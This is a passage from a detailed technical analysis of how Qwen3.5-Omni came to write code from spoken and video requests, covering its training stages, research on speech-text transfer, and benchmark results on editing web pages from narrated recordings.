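- flowcharts, diagrams and equations with the code or markup for them
- programming puzzles that involve a picture
- coding questions with images, such as posts from the programmers' help site Stack Overflow

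This is targeted training for writing code from pictures, and Qwen3-VL did well on three tests of that skill, all of which use still pictures. On Design2Code, in which a model reproduces a web page from a screenshot, the largest Qwen3-VL scored 92.0 without thinking mode, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a small reasoning budget (90.3) and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (88.9). Qwen3-VL scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1 at recreating charts (80.5 to 82.9) and lower than GPT-5 at writing SVG (69.8 to 74.5).

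Alibaba Cloud's launch post for *Qwen3-VL* also advertises code generation "from images or videos", but its only example is turning a design mockup, normally a still picture, into a Draw.io diagram or into HTML, CSS or JavaScript. The technical report lists no dataset that pairs video with code.

The Qwen team may have had training data that paired videos with code and left it out of the report. Or the model may have treated a video as a series of pictures and used what it had learned from screenshots. If so, Qwen3-VL could already do much of what the team later called an emergent capability, except for handling speech, and Alibaba had presented that as a routine improvement.

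The team also taught Qwen3-VL some smaller skills that help with a filmed request. The model learned to mark what a phrase refers to in a picture, using a point or a box, and to describe and locate the parts of a phone, desktop or web interface. A model with these skills has a better chance of finding the box someone is pointing at and recognising it as a button. The training videos included instructional material, though the team doesn't say what subjects it covered.

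The Qwen team appears to have seen skills transfer between kinds of input before. In one stage of post-training, it trained Qwen3-VL on a stronger model's answers, using only text. The team reports that this improved reasoning about both pictures and text, but it gives no separate figures for the effect.

The Qwen team has not said whether Qwen3.5 was trained on the same picture-and-code data, but it probably was, or on something better. Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen3.5 was trained on far more visual material than Qwen3 and outperforms Qwen3-VL at similar sizes, and the team had little reason to drop a dataset that worked. So the base version could very likely turn a picture into code before the team connected an audio encoder to it.

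If that's right, writing code from a picture was an existing skill, and writing it from a silent video may have been too. The only new parts would be taking the request as speech and combining that speech with video.

### Learning to understand speech

Qwen first trained the audio encoder separately, on 40 million hours of sound transcribed by Qwen3-ASR, the team's own speech-recognition model. Going by the team's ratio, about 14 million hours were in Chinese, 14 million in English and 12 million in other languages.

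Automatic transcripts probably contain mistakes in technical vocabulary. If Qwen3-ASR writes "Jason" when a speaker says "JSON", a common data format, the encoder learns from the wrong word. The Thinker may compensate for this later, since "save the scores as Jason" makes little sense in a request for a program.

The team then connected the encoders to the language model. In the first stage of pretraining, it kept the language model's parameters fixed and trained the sound and picture encoders separately, each with its own adapter, on sound or pictures paired with text. An adapter is a small network that converts an encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The team trained the adapters first, then the encoders.

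This stage can't have taught the model any programming, because nothing in the language model changed, but it probably still matters for coding. The audio encoder and its adapter had to do all the adjusting, learning to turn the sound of "a red button" into numbers that the language model could already use, much as it uses the typed words. Doing this well would let the language model use its existing skills, including coding, on spoken requests.

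### Four trillion tokens of mixed material

In the second stage, called the general stage, the Qwen team trained all of the model's parameters on a mixture of data.

| Material | Tokens (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.92 | 21.4% |
| Audio | 1.99 | 46.4% |
| Images | 0.95 | 22.1% |
| Video | 0.14 | 3.3% |
| Video with audio | 0.29 | 6.8% |
| Total | 4.29 | 100% |

The team gives the total as "approximately 4 trillion", which is probably 4.29 trillion rounded down. The shares in the table are calculated from 4.29 trillion, since shares of 4 trillion would add up to 107%.

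Audio makes up nearly half of the training mixture. At 6.25 tokens a second, its 1.99 trillion tokens would be about 88 million hours of sound, if the count excludes any accompanying text. Some of that sound must have been people talking about software, but the team doesn't break it down by subject.

Video with audio is the closest material to a filmed request, and there was much less of it. Most of the team's more than 100 million hours of "audio-visual" data must have been sound without pictures, unless Qwen used those hours in another stage, for which it gives no token counts. Spreading 0.29 trillion tokens over 100 million hours gives only 0.8 tokens a second, and the sound alone needs 6.25.

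The lower the picture quality, the more hours of video with sound 0.29 trillion tokens would cover. They would cover about 177,000 hours at 450 picture tokens a second, the rate for 720p at one frame a second, and about 760,000 hours at 100 picture tokens a second.

The training data could still include many programming lessons. If one hour in a thousand showed someone explaining a program while writing it, the data would have included between about 180 and 760 hours of such lessons. They aren't quite examples of audio-visual vibe coding, because the speaker is usually describing code already on the screen rather than requesting a program that doesn't exist yet.

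The text that came with the videos also matters. A caption like "a man explains a loop" teaches a model almost nothing about writing code. A transcription of the screen would be much more useful, since it would link the speech and pictures to a program. The Qwen team doesn't say which kinds of text it used.

Text made up about a fifth of the tokens and presumably included code. Training on new material can damage old skills, and the text probably helped to preserve them. Any damage to coding was small, since the finished Omni-Plus scored 65.6 on LiveCodeBench, a test of typed programming problems, and the Qwen3.5 model the team compared it with scored 67.1.

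In the third stage, the team raised the maximum length of a training sequence from 32,768 tokens to 262,144 and used a higher proportion of long audio and video. A one-minute 720p clip at the API's default settings takes about 36,400 tokens, slightly more than the second stage's limit. Unless Qwen used smaller or fewer frames in training, whole clips of that length could have fit only in the third stage.

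### Separate teachers for code, vision and audio

Post-training began with specialist distillation from several teacher models, each of which the team had trained with worked examples and reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists teachers for coding, vision, audio, basic reasoning and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps and often uses tools.

The coding teacher helps explain why Qwen3.5-Omni writes good programs from typed requests. The team counts coding among "text-related tasks", which suggests that this teacher worked mostly from typed requests. Coding exercises with screenshots could have gone to the vision teacher, or Qwen could have relied on what the model learned from pictures in pretraining.

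It is less clear which model the audio teacher started from. The team says every teacher started from the Qwen3.5 base version, but Qwen3.5 doesn't accept audio, so the team must have either added an audio encoder to it or started from the pretrained Omni model. Both models could already program, so the audio teacher might have answered a spoken coding request with code if it received one.

None of these teachers specialised in coding from speech or from video with sound, which fits the idea that nobody planned the combination. However, the team says that its post-training data included "mixed-modality" conversations, which combine different kinds of input. That category would include a filmed request for a program, but also a spoken question about a holiday video, and the team gives no examples of these conversations.

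### Answering speech as if it were text

After specialist distillation, the team found that the model still gave much worse answers to spoken questions than to typed ones, particularly in conversation. It was already strong at typed coding, so it knew how to program. The team gives no figures for the gap, either overall or for code.

After pretraining on trillions of tokens and then learning from specialist teacher models, the model still did not respond equally well to speech and text. Qwen had to add a training stage to correct this. This somewhat weakens the idea that the model's ability to code from speech and video appeared simply as training grew.

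In that stage, text-to-audio distillation, the team used pairs of requests with the same content, one typed and one spoken. The model answered the typed request, and the team then trained it to give the same answer to the spoken one. If *a* is the recording and *y* is the answer to the typed request, made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the aim is to raise the probability

P(*y* | *a*) = P(*y*₁ | *a*) × P(*y*₂ | *a*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *a*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

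Each factor is the probability that the model writes the next token of the good answer, given the recording and the tokens so far.

Suppose one of the requests was "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, or None if the list is empty." The model might answer the typed version like this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return None
    return max(numbers)
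```

Given the recording, the model might miss the last part of the request and go straight to `return max(numbers)`, which crashes on an empty list. For example, after the first line, it might give "if" a probability of 90% when the request is typed but only 20% when it is spoken. Training on the answer to the typed request raises the 20%. A common measure of the error at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the probability of "if" rose to 90%, this error would fall from 1.61 to 0.11.

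From this, the model would learn to follow the end of a spoken request as closely as the end of a typed one. It wouldn't learn anything new about Python, since it wrote the answer itself. Following speech more closely might also help with requests outside the training set, such as a description of a snake game in which the snake shrinks when it eats. Even a set with no coding requests might help, if the model learned to follow spoken instructions more carefully in general.

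The Qwen team doesn't say whether the set contained any coding requests. Speech synthesis can easily turn a large collection of typed requests into recordings, and a general collection would contain many requests for code. But many coding requests include pasted code, which is unpleasant to listen to, and the team was most concerned with spoken conversation, where people seldom want a program as the answer.

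If the set included coding requests, Qwen directly trained the model to write code from speech, even if it didn't think of the stage as coding training. The set could also have covered all of audio-visual vibe coding if some pairs came with a video, so that the model saw the same clip once with a typed request and once with a spoken one. But there is no sign of this, since the team mentions only audio and text when it describes the pairs.

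### Reinforcement learning on conversations

The last training stage used reinforcement learning on conversations with several turns to correct problems such as a changing persona, poorer attention to instructions in long conversations, and "code-switching", which here means slipping into another human language. The paper doesn't mention any reward for code that runs.

This stage may still have helped with spoken revisions. If a user asks for green buttons and later for larger ones, the new buttons should still be green. The team believes that this stage and text-to-audio distillation improved the model's ability to follow instructions, but the evidence is thin. Omni-Plus scored 52.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, against 51.1 for the comparable Qwen3.5 model, and the two tied on a similar test called IFEval.

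### Three meanings of "not trained for it"

When The Decoder wrote that the skill "wasn't specifically trained", readers could have understood this in at least three ways.

According to the published record, Qwen trained the model on code, speech and video. It is therefore wrong to read "without targeted training" as meaning that the model had no training on the parts of the task and picked up programming from sound and video.

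The record shows that Qwen taught the model the parts of this ability and also did some work to connect them, although some of the connections are better documented than others.

| Connection | Relevant training | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures to code | Screenshots and diagrams with matching code | Yes for Qwen3-VL, likely for Qwen3.5 |
| Video to code | Advertised for Qwen3-VL | No dataset listed |
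| Speech to pictures | Video with audio in pretraining | Yes |
| Speech to typed requests | Text-to-audio distillation | Yes, but not the subjects |
| Speech to code | Possibly part of the same distillation | No |
| Speech and video to code | None named | No |

The connections that Qwen did train explain much of this ability. If a model treats a spoken request almost like a typed one, and can write a page from a typed request and a sketch, then writing the page from a spoken request and a sketch is only a small further step. Video is harder because the model may also have to work out rules from movement.

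The narrowest reading is that the training data contained no examples of the exact task. The published record is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. This reading also best fits the Qwen team's description of the skill as emergent, because the other two readings conflict with the team's account of the training.

Qwen lists no such examples, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. The first stage of Qwen3-VL's post-training used about 1.2 million worked examples. In a dataset of that size, 3,000 filmed coding requests would make up 0.25%, and a short summary could easily omit them. The description of post-training for Qwen3.5-Omni's Thinker is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't give the number of examples used in any stage.

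It is also unclear how similar a training example has to be to count as the same task. A spoken request for a program with a screenshot attached is very close, and so is a typed request with a screen recording. The Qwen team could answer most of these questions by searching its post-training data for examples with sound or video in the request and code in the answer, and publishing the number of each kind.

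## Why would a skill learned from text work on speech and video?

A language model turns each typed token into a list of numbers, called a vector, by looking it up in a table. The encoders produce vectors of the same form from speech and pictures. If the vectors for the spoken phrase "a red button" affect the model in the same way as those for the typed words, the model can write the code for a red button when it hears the phrase, even if its training never included a spoken request for code. The same applies to a video frame if the vectors for a drawn box affect the model much as those for the word "box" do.

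In symbols, let *t* be a typed request and *a* a recording of someone saying it. *W* looks up the vectors for the typed tokens, *E* is the audio encoder with its adapter, and *g* is the rest of the model. The account requires that

*g*(*E*(*a*)) ≈ *g*(*W*(*t*)).

Because *g* is the same on both sides, every skill that works on typed requests, including coding, would carry over at once. The two sets of vectors don't have to be identical, because the condition concerns the model's response to them.

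Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built the most literal version of this idea. For each short stretch of sound, their system picks 16 of the roughly 152,000 vectors in a Qwen2.5 model's token table and mixes them. The language model receives only these mixtures, yet it transcribed clear English speech with 3.98% of words wrong and correctly named the emotion in the speaker's voice in 84.3% of test recordings. Vectors made for text can therefore represent speech, including some of the tone that a transcript loses. However, the team also had to retrain part of the language model, which then became worse at following typed instructions.

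Qwen's description of Qwen3.5-Omni mentions no restriction that limits its encoders to the vectors used for text. The encoders can produce other vectors, so how similarly the model handles speech and text depends on training.

### Speech models trained without spoken instructions

Recordings of requests paired with good answers were scarce in 2023, so several teams found a way to use recordings with transcripts, which were plentiful. Their experiments are still the cleanest test of the basic account.

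In *AudioChatLlama*, Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) started with Llama-2-chat, a text model with 7 billion parameters, and kept them all fixed. They gave it short passages, one at a time, from the transcripts of 45,000 hours of English audiobooks and saved its replies. They then trained an audio encoder until the model gave the same replies to the recordings. Many passages were sentence fragments that made no sense as requests, and the model often apologised or guessed at their meaning. This didn't matter much, because the encoder only had to get the model to respond to each recording as it had to the transcript.

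The resulting model, AudioChatLlama, answered spoken trivia questions, which it had never seen in training. The team compared it with a cascade that transcribed the question first. When the transcriber got 37.5% of the words wrong, AudioChatLlama answered 52% of questions correctly and the cascade answered 40%. When the transcriber got only 4.3% wrong, both scored 80%. Each figure comes from 50 questions, so the 12-point lead is a difference of six questions.

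In one spoken programming request, the speaker wanted to add a GitHub repository with `git remote add`, but the transcriber produced "gi hub reble". The cascade then explained how to use something called "GiRemote", while AudioChatLlama interpreted the request correctly. But AudioChatLlama also answered a question about the historian Joseph Scaliger with facts about the economist Joseph Schumpeter, although the transcriber had got the name right. A similar mistake in a coding request could put the wrong software library into the program.

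In *BLSP*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) went further by training only the adapter between a fixed audio encoder and a fixed language model. The language model first wrote continuations of 8.8 million transcripts, and the adapter was then trained so that the model would produce the same continuations from the audio. On questions about recordings, ChatGPT judged 88.5% of the model's answers acceptable. The same language model scored 94.5% when given a correct transcript and 88.6% in a cascade trained on the same speech.

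An identical adapter trained to produce transcripts instead of continuations had an acceptance rate of 0%. With it, the model transcribed the recording regardless of the instruction. Recognising the words was not enough for the model to apply its other skills to them.

In *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, Held, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to build DiVA from Llama 3 and only 3,500 hours of people reading text aloud. In a blind comparison with Qwen2-Audio, whose makers had used more than 370,000 hours of audio, 53 users preferred DiVA's answer 72% of the time.

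DiVA's training had two goals, which the team also tested separately. When the model was trained only to make speech vectors resemble word vectors, its output was often incoherent. When it was trained only to respond to speech as it would to the same words typed, it answered spoken questions well but ignored typed instructions that came with them. Told to translate the speech, it answered in the requested language only 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% when trained on both goals. Small differences between vectors can evidently have large effects, so training has to match the model's responses as well as the vectors.

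DiVA also inherited Llama 3's tendency to write Chinese and Japanese translations in the Latin alphabet, and showed it with spoken input. Nobody would teach this fault on purpose, so it is good evidence that the behaviour came from the text model. Fathullah and colleagues similarly point out that a skill missing from the text model will be missing from the speech model too.

These models are old and small, but the language models inside them stayed fixed while they learned to accept speech, so their ability to answer questions must have come from text. Qwen3.5-Omni is a less clear case because Qwen trained all of its parameters on mixed material. Its text-to-audio distillation applies the same principle to a much larger model. None of the three earlier studies scored programs written from speech, but nothing about the method suggests that code would be an exception.

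### Do speech, pictures and code meet inside the model?

If the basic account is right, different inputs with the same meaning should produce similar vectors somewhere inside the model. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that this happens in the middle layers, which they compare to a hub in the human brain that may combine information from the senses.

Their main tool, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer and calculates which token the model would write if it stopped there. For example, after a comma in a Python list, the last layers of Llama-2 predict the next item, but the middle layers lean towards the English word "and". In LLaVA, which accepts images, the word in the entire vocabulary nearest to a patch of plain colour was the name of that colour up to about a fifth of the time. In SALMONN, which accepts sound, a recording of a quacking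 duck would typically be closer to "duck quacking" than to an unrelated label.

The similarity could be a side effect that doesn't affect the answer. To test this, the team used English words to change vectors inside the models and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

| Input | Change inside the model | Result at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+" | Towards a smaller number | Over 90% of 846 sums changed as predicted |
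| Python's `range(end)` | Towards "start" and away from "end" | 67% of 159 calls became `range(0, end)` |
| Images with two colours | One colour swapped for the word for another | Over 80% of 48 answers named the new colour and the untouched one |
| Animal sounds | Towards the name of another animal | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as predicted |

The arithmetic result is the most convincing. The model wrote "4=1+2+1", so it used the smaller number and then corrected the sum. The change affected a value the model then used in its calculation, rather than just making one word more likely.

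These experiments show that the shared vectors influence the output, but each change involved a single simple concept. Even with unaltered vectors, the image model failed at harder questions, such as where colours were relative to each other. A web page depends heavily on such spatial relations. The sounds were animal noises rather than speech, and no experiment started with a sound or picture and ended with code. The study therefore supports the mechanism but does not show that it can carry a complete description of a program.

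Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found that models also represent the task itself in a form shared between text and images. When they extracted a vector for a task from text and inserted it while a model processed an image, the model did that task on the image. This worked even when the vector came from the original language model, before it had learned to accept images. The representation of a task like "write the code for this" could therefore carry over from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.5-Omni, though the study didn't test that pair.

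In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) found words from the transcript in the internal vectors of speech models that had only been asked a question. Selectively erasing this text information showed that the models needed it to answer. Billa also compared Ultravox, a speech model, with a cascade built on the same language model. When both chose the wrong topic for a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these cases, so most of the mistakes came from the language model rather than mishearing.

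Ultravox is a single system, but it behaves much like a cascade, in which a dictation program passes text to a chatbot. Not every speech model does, as Qwen2-Audio's outputs agreed less with those of its matching cascade. If Qwen3.5-Omni works like Ultravox, it handles a purely spoken coding request in much the same way as Karpathy's original set-up with SuperWhisper. Outside researchers can't check this because they don't have the model's weights.

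### How much does speaking a request cost?

A skill learned from text can transfer in two ways, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. In the first, the model only has to accept speech in place of text, as with "Write a snake game", which means the same thing typed or spoken. In the second, the model has to combine speech and video, as when a user points at a button and says "Make this one bigger", because neither the words nor the video is enough alone.

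The speech models of 2023 and 2024 are evidence that speech can replace text as input, but later studies measured a loss in quality. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that speech models did about 25% worse on spoken input than the text models they were built from did on typed input. It attributes about a third of the loss to damage that speech training did to the language model, and the rest to a poor match between speech and text.

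*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found that models reason consistently worse through voice interfaces, even with clean audio and extra thinking time. The study suggests that careful reasoning conflicts with the need to reply quickly in conversation. That conflict matters less when someone uploads a recording and waits a minute for a program.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four models the same questions in typed and spoken form. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, including a test in which a separate program transcribed the speech first.

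| Test | Typed | Spoken | Transcribed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechMMLU (knowledge) | 73.5% | 70.2% | 59.2% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 72.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |

Most of the loss on BBH came from "web of lies" puzzles. Each one is a chain of statements, such as "Ann says Ben lies" and "Cara says Ann tells the truth", and the model must work out whether the last person is truthful. It solved 89.6% of these puzzles when they were typed and 52.0% when they were spoken, which is about the same as guessing. On navigation puzzles, it scored 58.0% both ways.

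*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same weakness in a Qwen model and in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. With the web-of-lies puzzles excluded, the Qwen model did 1.9 points better with speech than with text, and Phi-4's gap between speech and text fell from 13.1 points to 3.9. The models seemed to mix up the people in the puzzles. Prompting them to list the people before answering raised their scores on the spoken puzzles by 16.4 and 24.4 points.

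Some requests for programs make similar demands. For example, a user might say that the start button hides the menu, that the pause button brings it back, and that neither does anything after the game ends. Asking the model to first list the buttons and their effects might help, although the study didn't test this with code.

A model can have similar internal vectors for speech and text and still fail badly on speech. Hsu, Tian and colleagues found that speech and text had similar vectors in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. The difference appeared in the last six layers, where the model settles on an answer. On questions it got right only when typed, the model favoured the correct answer less strongly in those layers when the question was spoken.

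One possible reason models do worse on speech than on text is that speech takes up more tokens. In its last layers, Qwen2.5-Omni typically spread most of its attention over almost four times as many tokens for speech as for text. Concentrating its attention made the model prefer one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster corrected 61 of 178 errors that occurred only with speech, but it also made some other answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose by just 2.2 points.

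Qwen3.5-Omni uses a quarter as many audio tokens per second as Qwen2.5-Omni, which might reduce this problem, but the evidence is mixed. Merging audio tokens inside Qwen2.5-Omni raised accuracy by 0.5 points in one set-up and lowered it by 1.5 points in another.

Better training has narrowed the gap since then. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-Omni to 76.8% on spoken reasoning questions and 78.6% on typed ones. Simple distillation reached 72.9% on the spoken questions. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model with an average gap of 0.7%, though every speech model in that study had a larger gap on tasks that needed more reasoning.

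The evidence that spoken words can replace typed ones is therefore strong for short, self-contained requests but weaker for requests with many interdependent parts. Most of these studies tested models of about 7 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus has hundreds of billions and may lose less performance when requests are spoken instead of typed.

### When neither speech nor pictures are enough

Evidence about combining inputs is less encouraging. *OmniACBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave eight omnimodal models a written sentence, a spoken instruction and an image, and asked them to read the sentence aloud in a way that suited the image. For example, if the instruction was about how softly to speak, a picture of a library would call for a whisper.

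The models could do each part of the task separately. They read sentences accurately, a spoken instruction hardly affected their accuracy, and they picked the right manner of speaking for an image in 92% to 98% of multiple-choice questions. But most did little better than chance on the full task. Qwen3-Omni chose a fitting emotion 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and made about 20 times as many word errors as when it only read the sentence.

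Much of the failure came from speech output. Most models couldn't whisper or change their accent even when given exact typed instructions. In Qwen3-Omni, the right manner of speaking was still detectable inside the Thinker but had vanished by the time the signal reached the Talker. This problem wouldn't affect audio-visual vibe coding, because the code comes from the Thinker.

MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best model in the study, adjusted its speaking speed fairly well when it got all the information as text, but did worse when the instruction was spoken or the context was an image. It produced the same kind of speech each time, so the difference must come from how it combined its inputs.

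In *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (November 2026), Xin, Wang and colleagues tested the text answers of models including Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash. They generated 1,000 short videos in which people speak, often to ask an assistant for help. The right answer depends on the scene. For instance, someone who asks how to use the clear space in the middle of a table needs a work area if they are painting, but a display area if visitors are looking at the finished pictures.

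Another AI model graded each answer. An answer earned half marks if it was in the right language and addressed the right request, and full marks if it also fitted the scene and gave workable help. When no answer was needed, the model had to stay silent. Gemini3.7-Flash had the best overall score, 59.6 out of 100. Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash scored 34.2, slightly below the older Qwen3-Omni-Instruct at 35.7.

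| Type of request | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Gemini3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 45.3 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Request revised in speech | 39.6 | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| Request limited by a gesture or other nonverbal cue | 18.6 | 43.0 | 41.9 |
| Request involving several people's needs | 3.7 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

Scores fall sharply when the words don't contain the whole request. The third row is the closest to pointing at a button and saying "this one", and Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash did badly on it. The study didn't include the larger Plus version, which might do better. Reasoning before answering seems to help with such requests, since Qwen3-Omni scored 9.1 points higher overall with thinking mode than without it.

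Gemini3.7-Flash identified the right request in 74.4% of cases but met its requirements in only 42.6%. Speech recognition doesn't explain the gap. Adding the spoken request as text improved 27 of the 30 model configurations but hardly changed the strongest ones, which already recognized the words but had trouble applying them to the scene.

The study also included pairs of videos with the same request but one important difference, such as whether the speaker was painting or showing visitors around. A model that detects the difference should tend to get both right. The top five models fully passed both versions in 19.5% of pairs, close to the 19.0% expected if the two results were independent. Many correct answers may therefore have been default responses that happened to suit the scene.

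The study doesn't test code-writing, which is quite different from giving advice about a table. The spoken and visual parts of a coding request may also be easier to combine. In Alibaba's web-page demonstration, the sketch supplied the layout and the speech supplied the changes, so the model could interpret each separately. Training on screenshots and typed instructions should prepare it well for that. There is much less reason to expect reliable results when the user points at one of three similar buttons, or says "it should bounce like that" while a ball crosses the screen.

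## How well does it code from speech and video?

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* names audio-visual vibe coding but gives no score for it in any results table. The Qwen team claims state-of-the-art results across 215 tests and subtasks, counting speech recognition and translation separately for individual languages. None of the categories it lists involves writing code from a recording.

The closest public measurement dates from September 2026 and covers edits to existing web pages. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made about one in eight of the requested edits when it worked directly from narrated screen recordings. It did much better when it wrote the request down first.

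### Scores for the separate skills

The Qwen team did test most of the skills that a filmed coding request needs, one at a time.

| Test | What the model does | Plus | Flash | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solves typed programming problems | 65.6 | 56.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct: 67.1 |
| VoiceBench | Answers spoken requests | 93.1 | 87.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 88.9 |
| MVBench | Answers questions about videos | 79.0 | 70.8 | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct: 76.7 |
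| Qualcomm IVD | Answers spoken questions about live video | 68.5 | 66.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 66.2 |
| OmniGAIA | Uses tools such as web search | 57.2 | 33.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 68.9 |

Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct takes text and pictures but no sound. Flash is nine points behind Plus on programming and 23 behind on tool use, so a good demonstration by Plus is weak evidence of how well Flash would do.

Of these tests, Qualcomm IVD has the inputs most like those of audio-visual vibe coding, because the question is spoken and the answer depends on the video. Plus beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on it by 2.3 points. But *Qwen3.8-Omni*, a later paper from the same team, reports 65.6 for Plus, which would put it just behind Gemini's original score. A different model version or different settings could explain the lower score, but a lead of two or three points is too small to rely on in any case.

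These scores can't be combined into a score for coding from speech and video. Suppose a model understands 70% of filmed requests and can write a working program for 70% of the same requests when someone types them. If both kinds of failure always occur on the same requests, it succeeds on 70% of the filmed ones. If the failures are unrelated, it succeeds on 49%, and if they never coincide, on 40%.

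Even that range assumes both tests use the same requests, which these don't. A LiveCodeBench problem is a complete written specification, often for a tricky algorithm that a snake game doesn't need. A question about a video usually needs one fact from the clip, while a program may need twenty, and missing a single rule can spoil it. A model might also handle each task well on its own but do worse when it has to do both at once, as seems to happen with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

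### Editing a page from a narrated recording

For *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026), paid annotators recorded themselves asking for changes to a web page while pointing at parts of it with the cursor. Their requests are full of phrases like "move this below that". The 918 recordings cover 129 pages and have a median length of just over two minutes. About half are in Chinese and half in English. Each recording contains 10 to 20 steps, including at least one in which the speaker changes their mind.

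The words alone are rarely enough to tell which part of the page the speaker means. The team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a transcript of each recording and the page's code, but no video, and asked which part of the page each step referred to. In 77% of the recordings, it identified fewer than half of these parts. Because the video is usually needed, the test is much more informative than Alibaba's snake game.

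In the main task, the model receives the recording and the page's HTML and returns the whole edited page. An AI judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, checks the new code against a list of the requested changes. The final score is a weighted average of four parts:

score = 0.10 × *G* + 0.50 × *E* + 0.20 × *N* + 0.20 × *R*

*G* is the share of steps in which the model changed the right part of the page, and *E* is the share of requested edits it made correctly. *N* falls when the model damages something it should have left alone, and *R* measures how well it followed the speaker's changes of mind. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got the following results.

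| Part of the score | Result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right part of the page (*G*) | 20.79 | 0.10 | 2.1 |
| Requested edits made (*E*) | 11.86 | 0.50 | 5.9 |
| No damage elsewhere (*N*) | 75.46 | 0.20 | 15.1 |
| Changes of mind (*R*) | 32.28 | 0.20 | 6.5 |
| Total | | | 29.6 |

Plus scored 29.6, a poor result given that a model that returned every page unchanged would get 20 points. About half of Plus's points came from leaving the page alone. It ranked ninth of the 15 models that could do the task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best score, 51.17. An average recording contains about ten ordinary edits, excluding those the speaker later cancelled, and Plus made little more than one of them.

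The judge may be too strict. A human evaluator who checked a sample of pages from four models scored *E* 10.65 points higher on average. Even with those points added to its result, Plus would still make fewer than one edit in four.

Han and colleagues also had the models watch the same recordings and list the requested changes without seeing the page's code. They scored each list by how many items matched the requests. If a speaker asks for 15 changes and the model lists 13, of which 8 have the right target, its score for targets is 2 × 8 / (15 + 13) = 57%. A second score covers the action, such as "make it blue", and the final score is the average of the two.

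Plus scored 49.14 on this task, the highest of 17 models, but it effectively tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored only 0.23 points lower. The team then had DeepSeek-v4-pro, which saw neither the video nor the speaker, edit the page using each list. With the lists from Plus, the pages scored 51.08, and the share of edits made correctly rose from 11.86% to 41.72%. Plus evidently understood many requests that it failed to carry out itself.

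### Where the points go

Weak programming only partly explains this. On a sample of 300 recordings, the team had both models edit the pages twice, once from the list Plus had written and once from a correct list based on the annotators' notes.

| Instructions | Plus edits the page | DeepSeek-v4-pro edits the page |
|---|---|---|
| List written by Plus | 45.20 | 50.32 |
| Correct list | 67.43 | 89.35 |

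Given correct written instructions, Plus scored 67.43, more than twice the 29.56 it scored directly from the recordings. It is a usable page editor, though mediocre compared with DeepSeek-v4-pro. When it worked from its own list, its score fell by 22 points because the list contained mistakes and omissions. Working directly from the recordings lowered the score by roughly another 16 points. This figure is approximate because the direct score comes from all 918 recordings, not just the 300 used for the other scores.

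The 16 points come from letting the model write down what the speaker wants before it starts on the HTML, since the model and the information in the recording are the same in both cases. Qwen3.5-Omni has no thinking mode, so without this step it must work out fifteen spoken changes while writing the page. A user could probably get better results by first asking for a numbered list of changes, correcting any mistakes in it, and then asking for the code.

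The model can generate code "directly" from audio-visual instructions, as the team says, but it does so badly on this task, and going through text first works better. Its ability to edit a page from typed instructions carries over only partly to recordings.

Accuracy also varied by type of edit. Working directly from the recording, Plus got both the target and the change right for 25% of text rewrites and 18% of colour changes, but under 2% of moves. To move something, the model has to locate both the item and its destination, then rearrange the code without breaking the layout. DeepSeek-v4-pro, using the lists from Plus, got 24% of moves and 61% of colour changes right.

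These recordings are harder than Alibaba's published demonstrations. Creating one simple new page is far less demanding than making fifteen changes to a page full of existing code, so Plus may well succeed more often on small requests. But the judge read the code instead of using the page, so a high score wouldn't have shown that Plus can write a working game. Most of the edits concerned appearance, yet apart from a check on replaced images, nobody checked whether the edited pages looked right.

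Nine of the ten researchers list an Alibaba affiliation, and two of them, Yunfei Chu and Jin Xu, also worked on earlier Qwen audio models. They had no obvious reason to make Plus look bad at direct editing, so its low score there is more believable. Its first place on the listing task deserves a little more caution. *Qwen3.8-Omni* repeats both results, rounded to 29.6 and 49.1, so it is not a second measurement.

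### The value of hearing the request

Han and colleagues also changed Plus's input, which gives the best available evidence on whether the model uses the sound and video together.

| Input | Direct editing | Listing the changes | List carried out by DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 23.59 | 28.65 | 31.07 |
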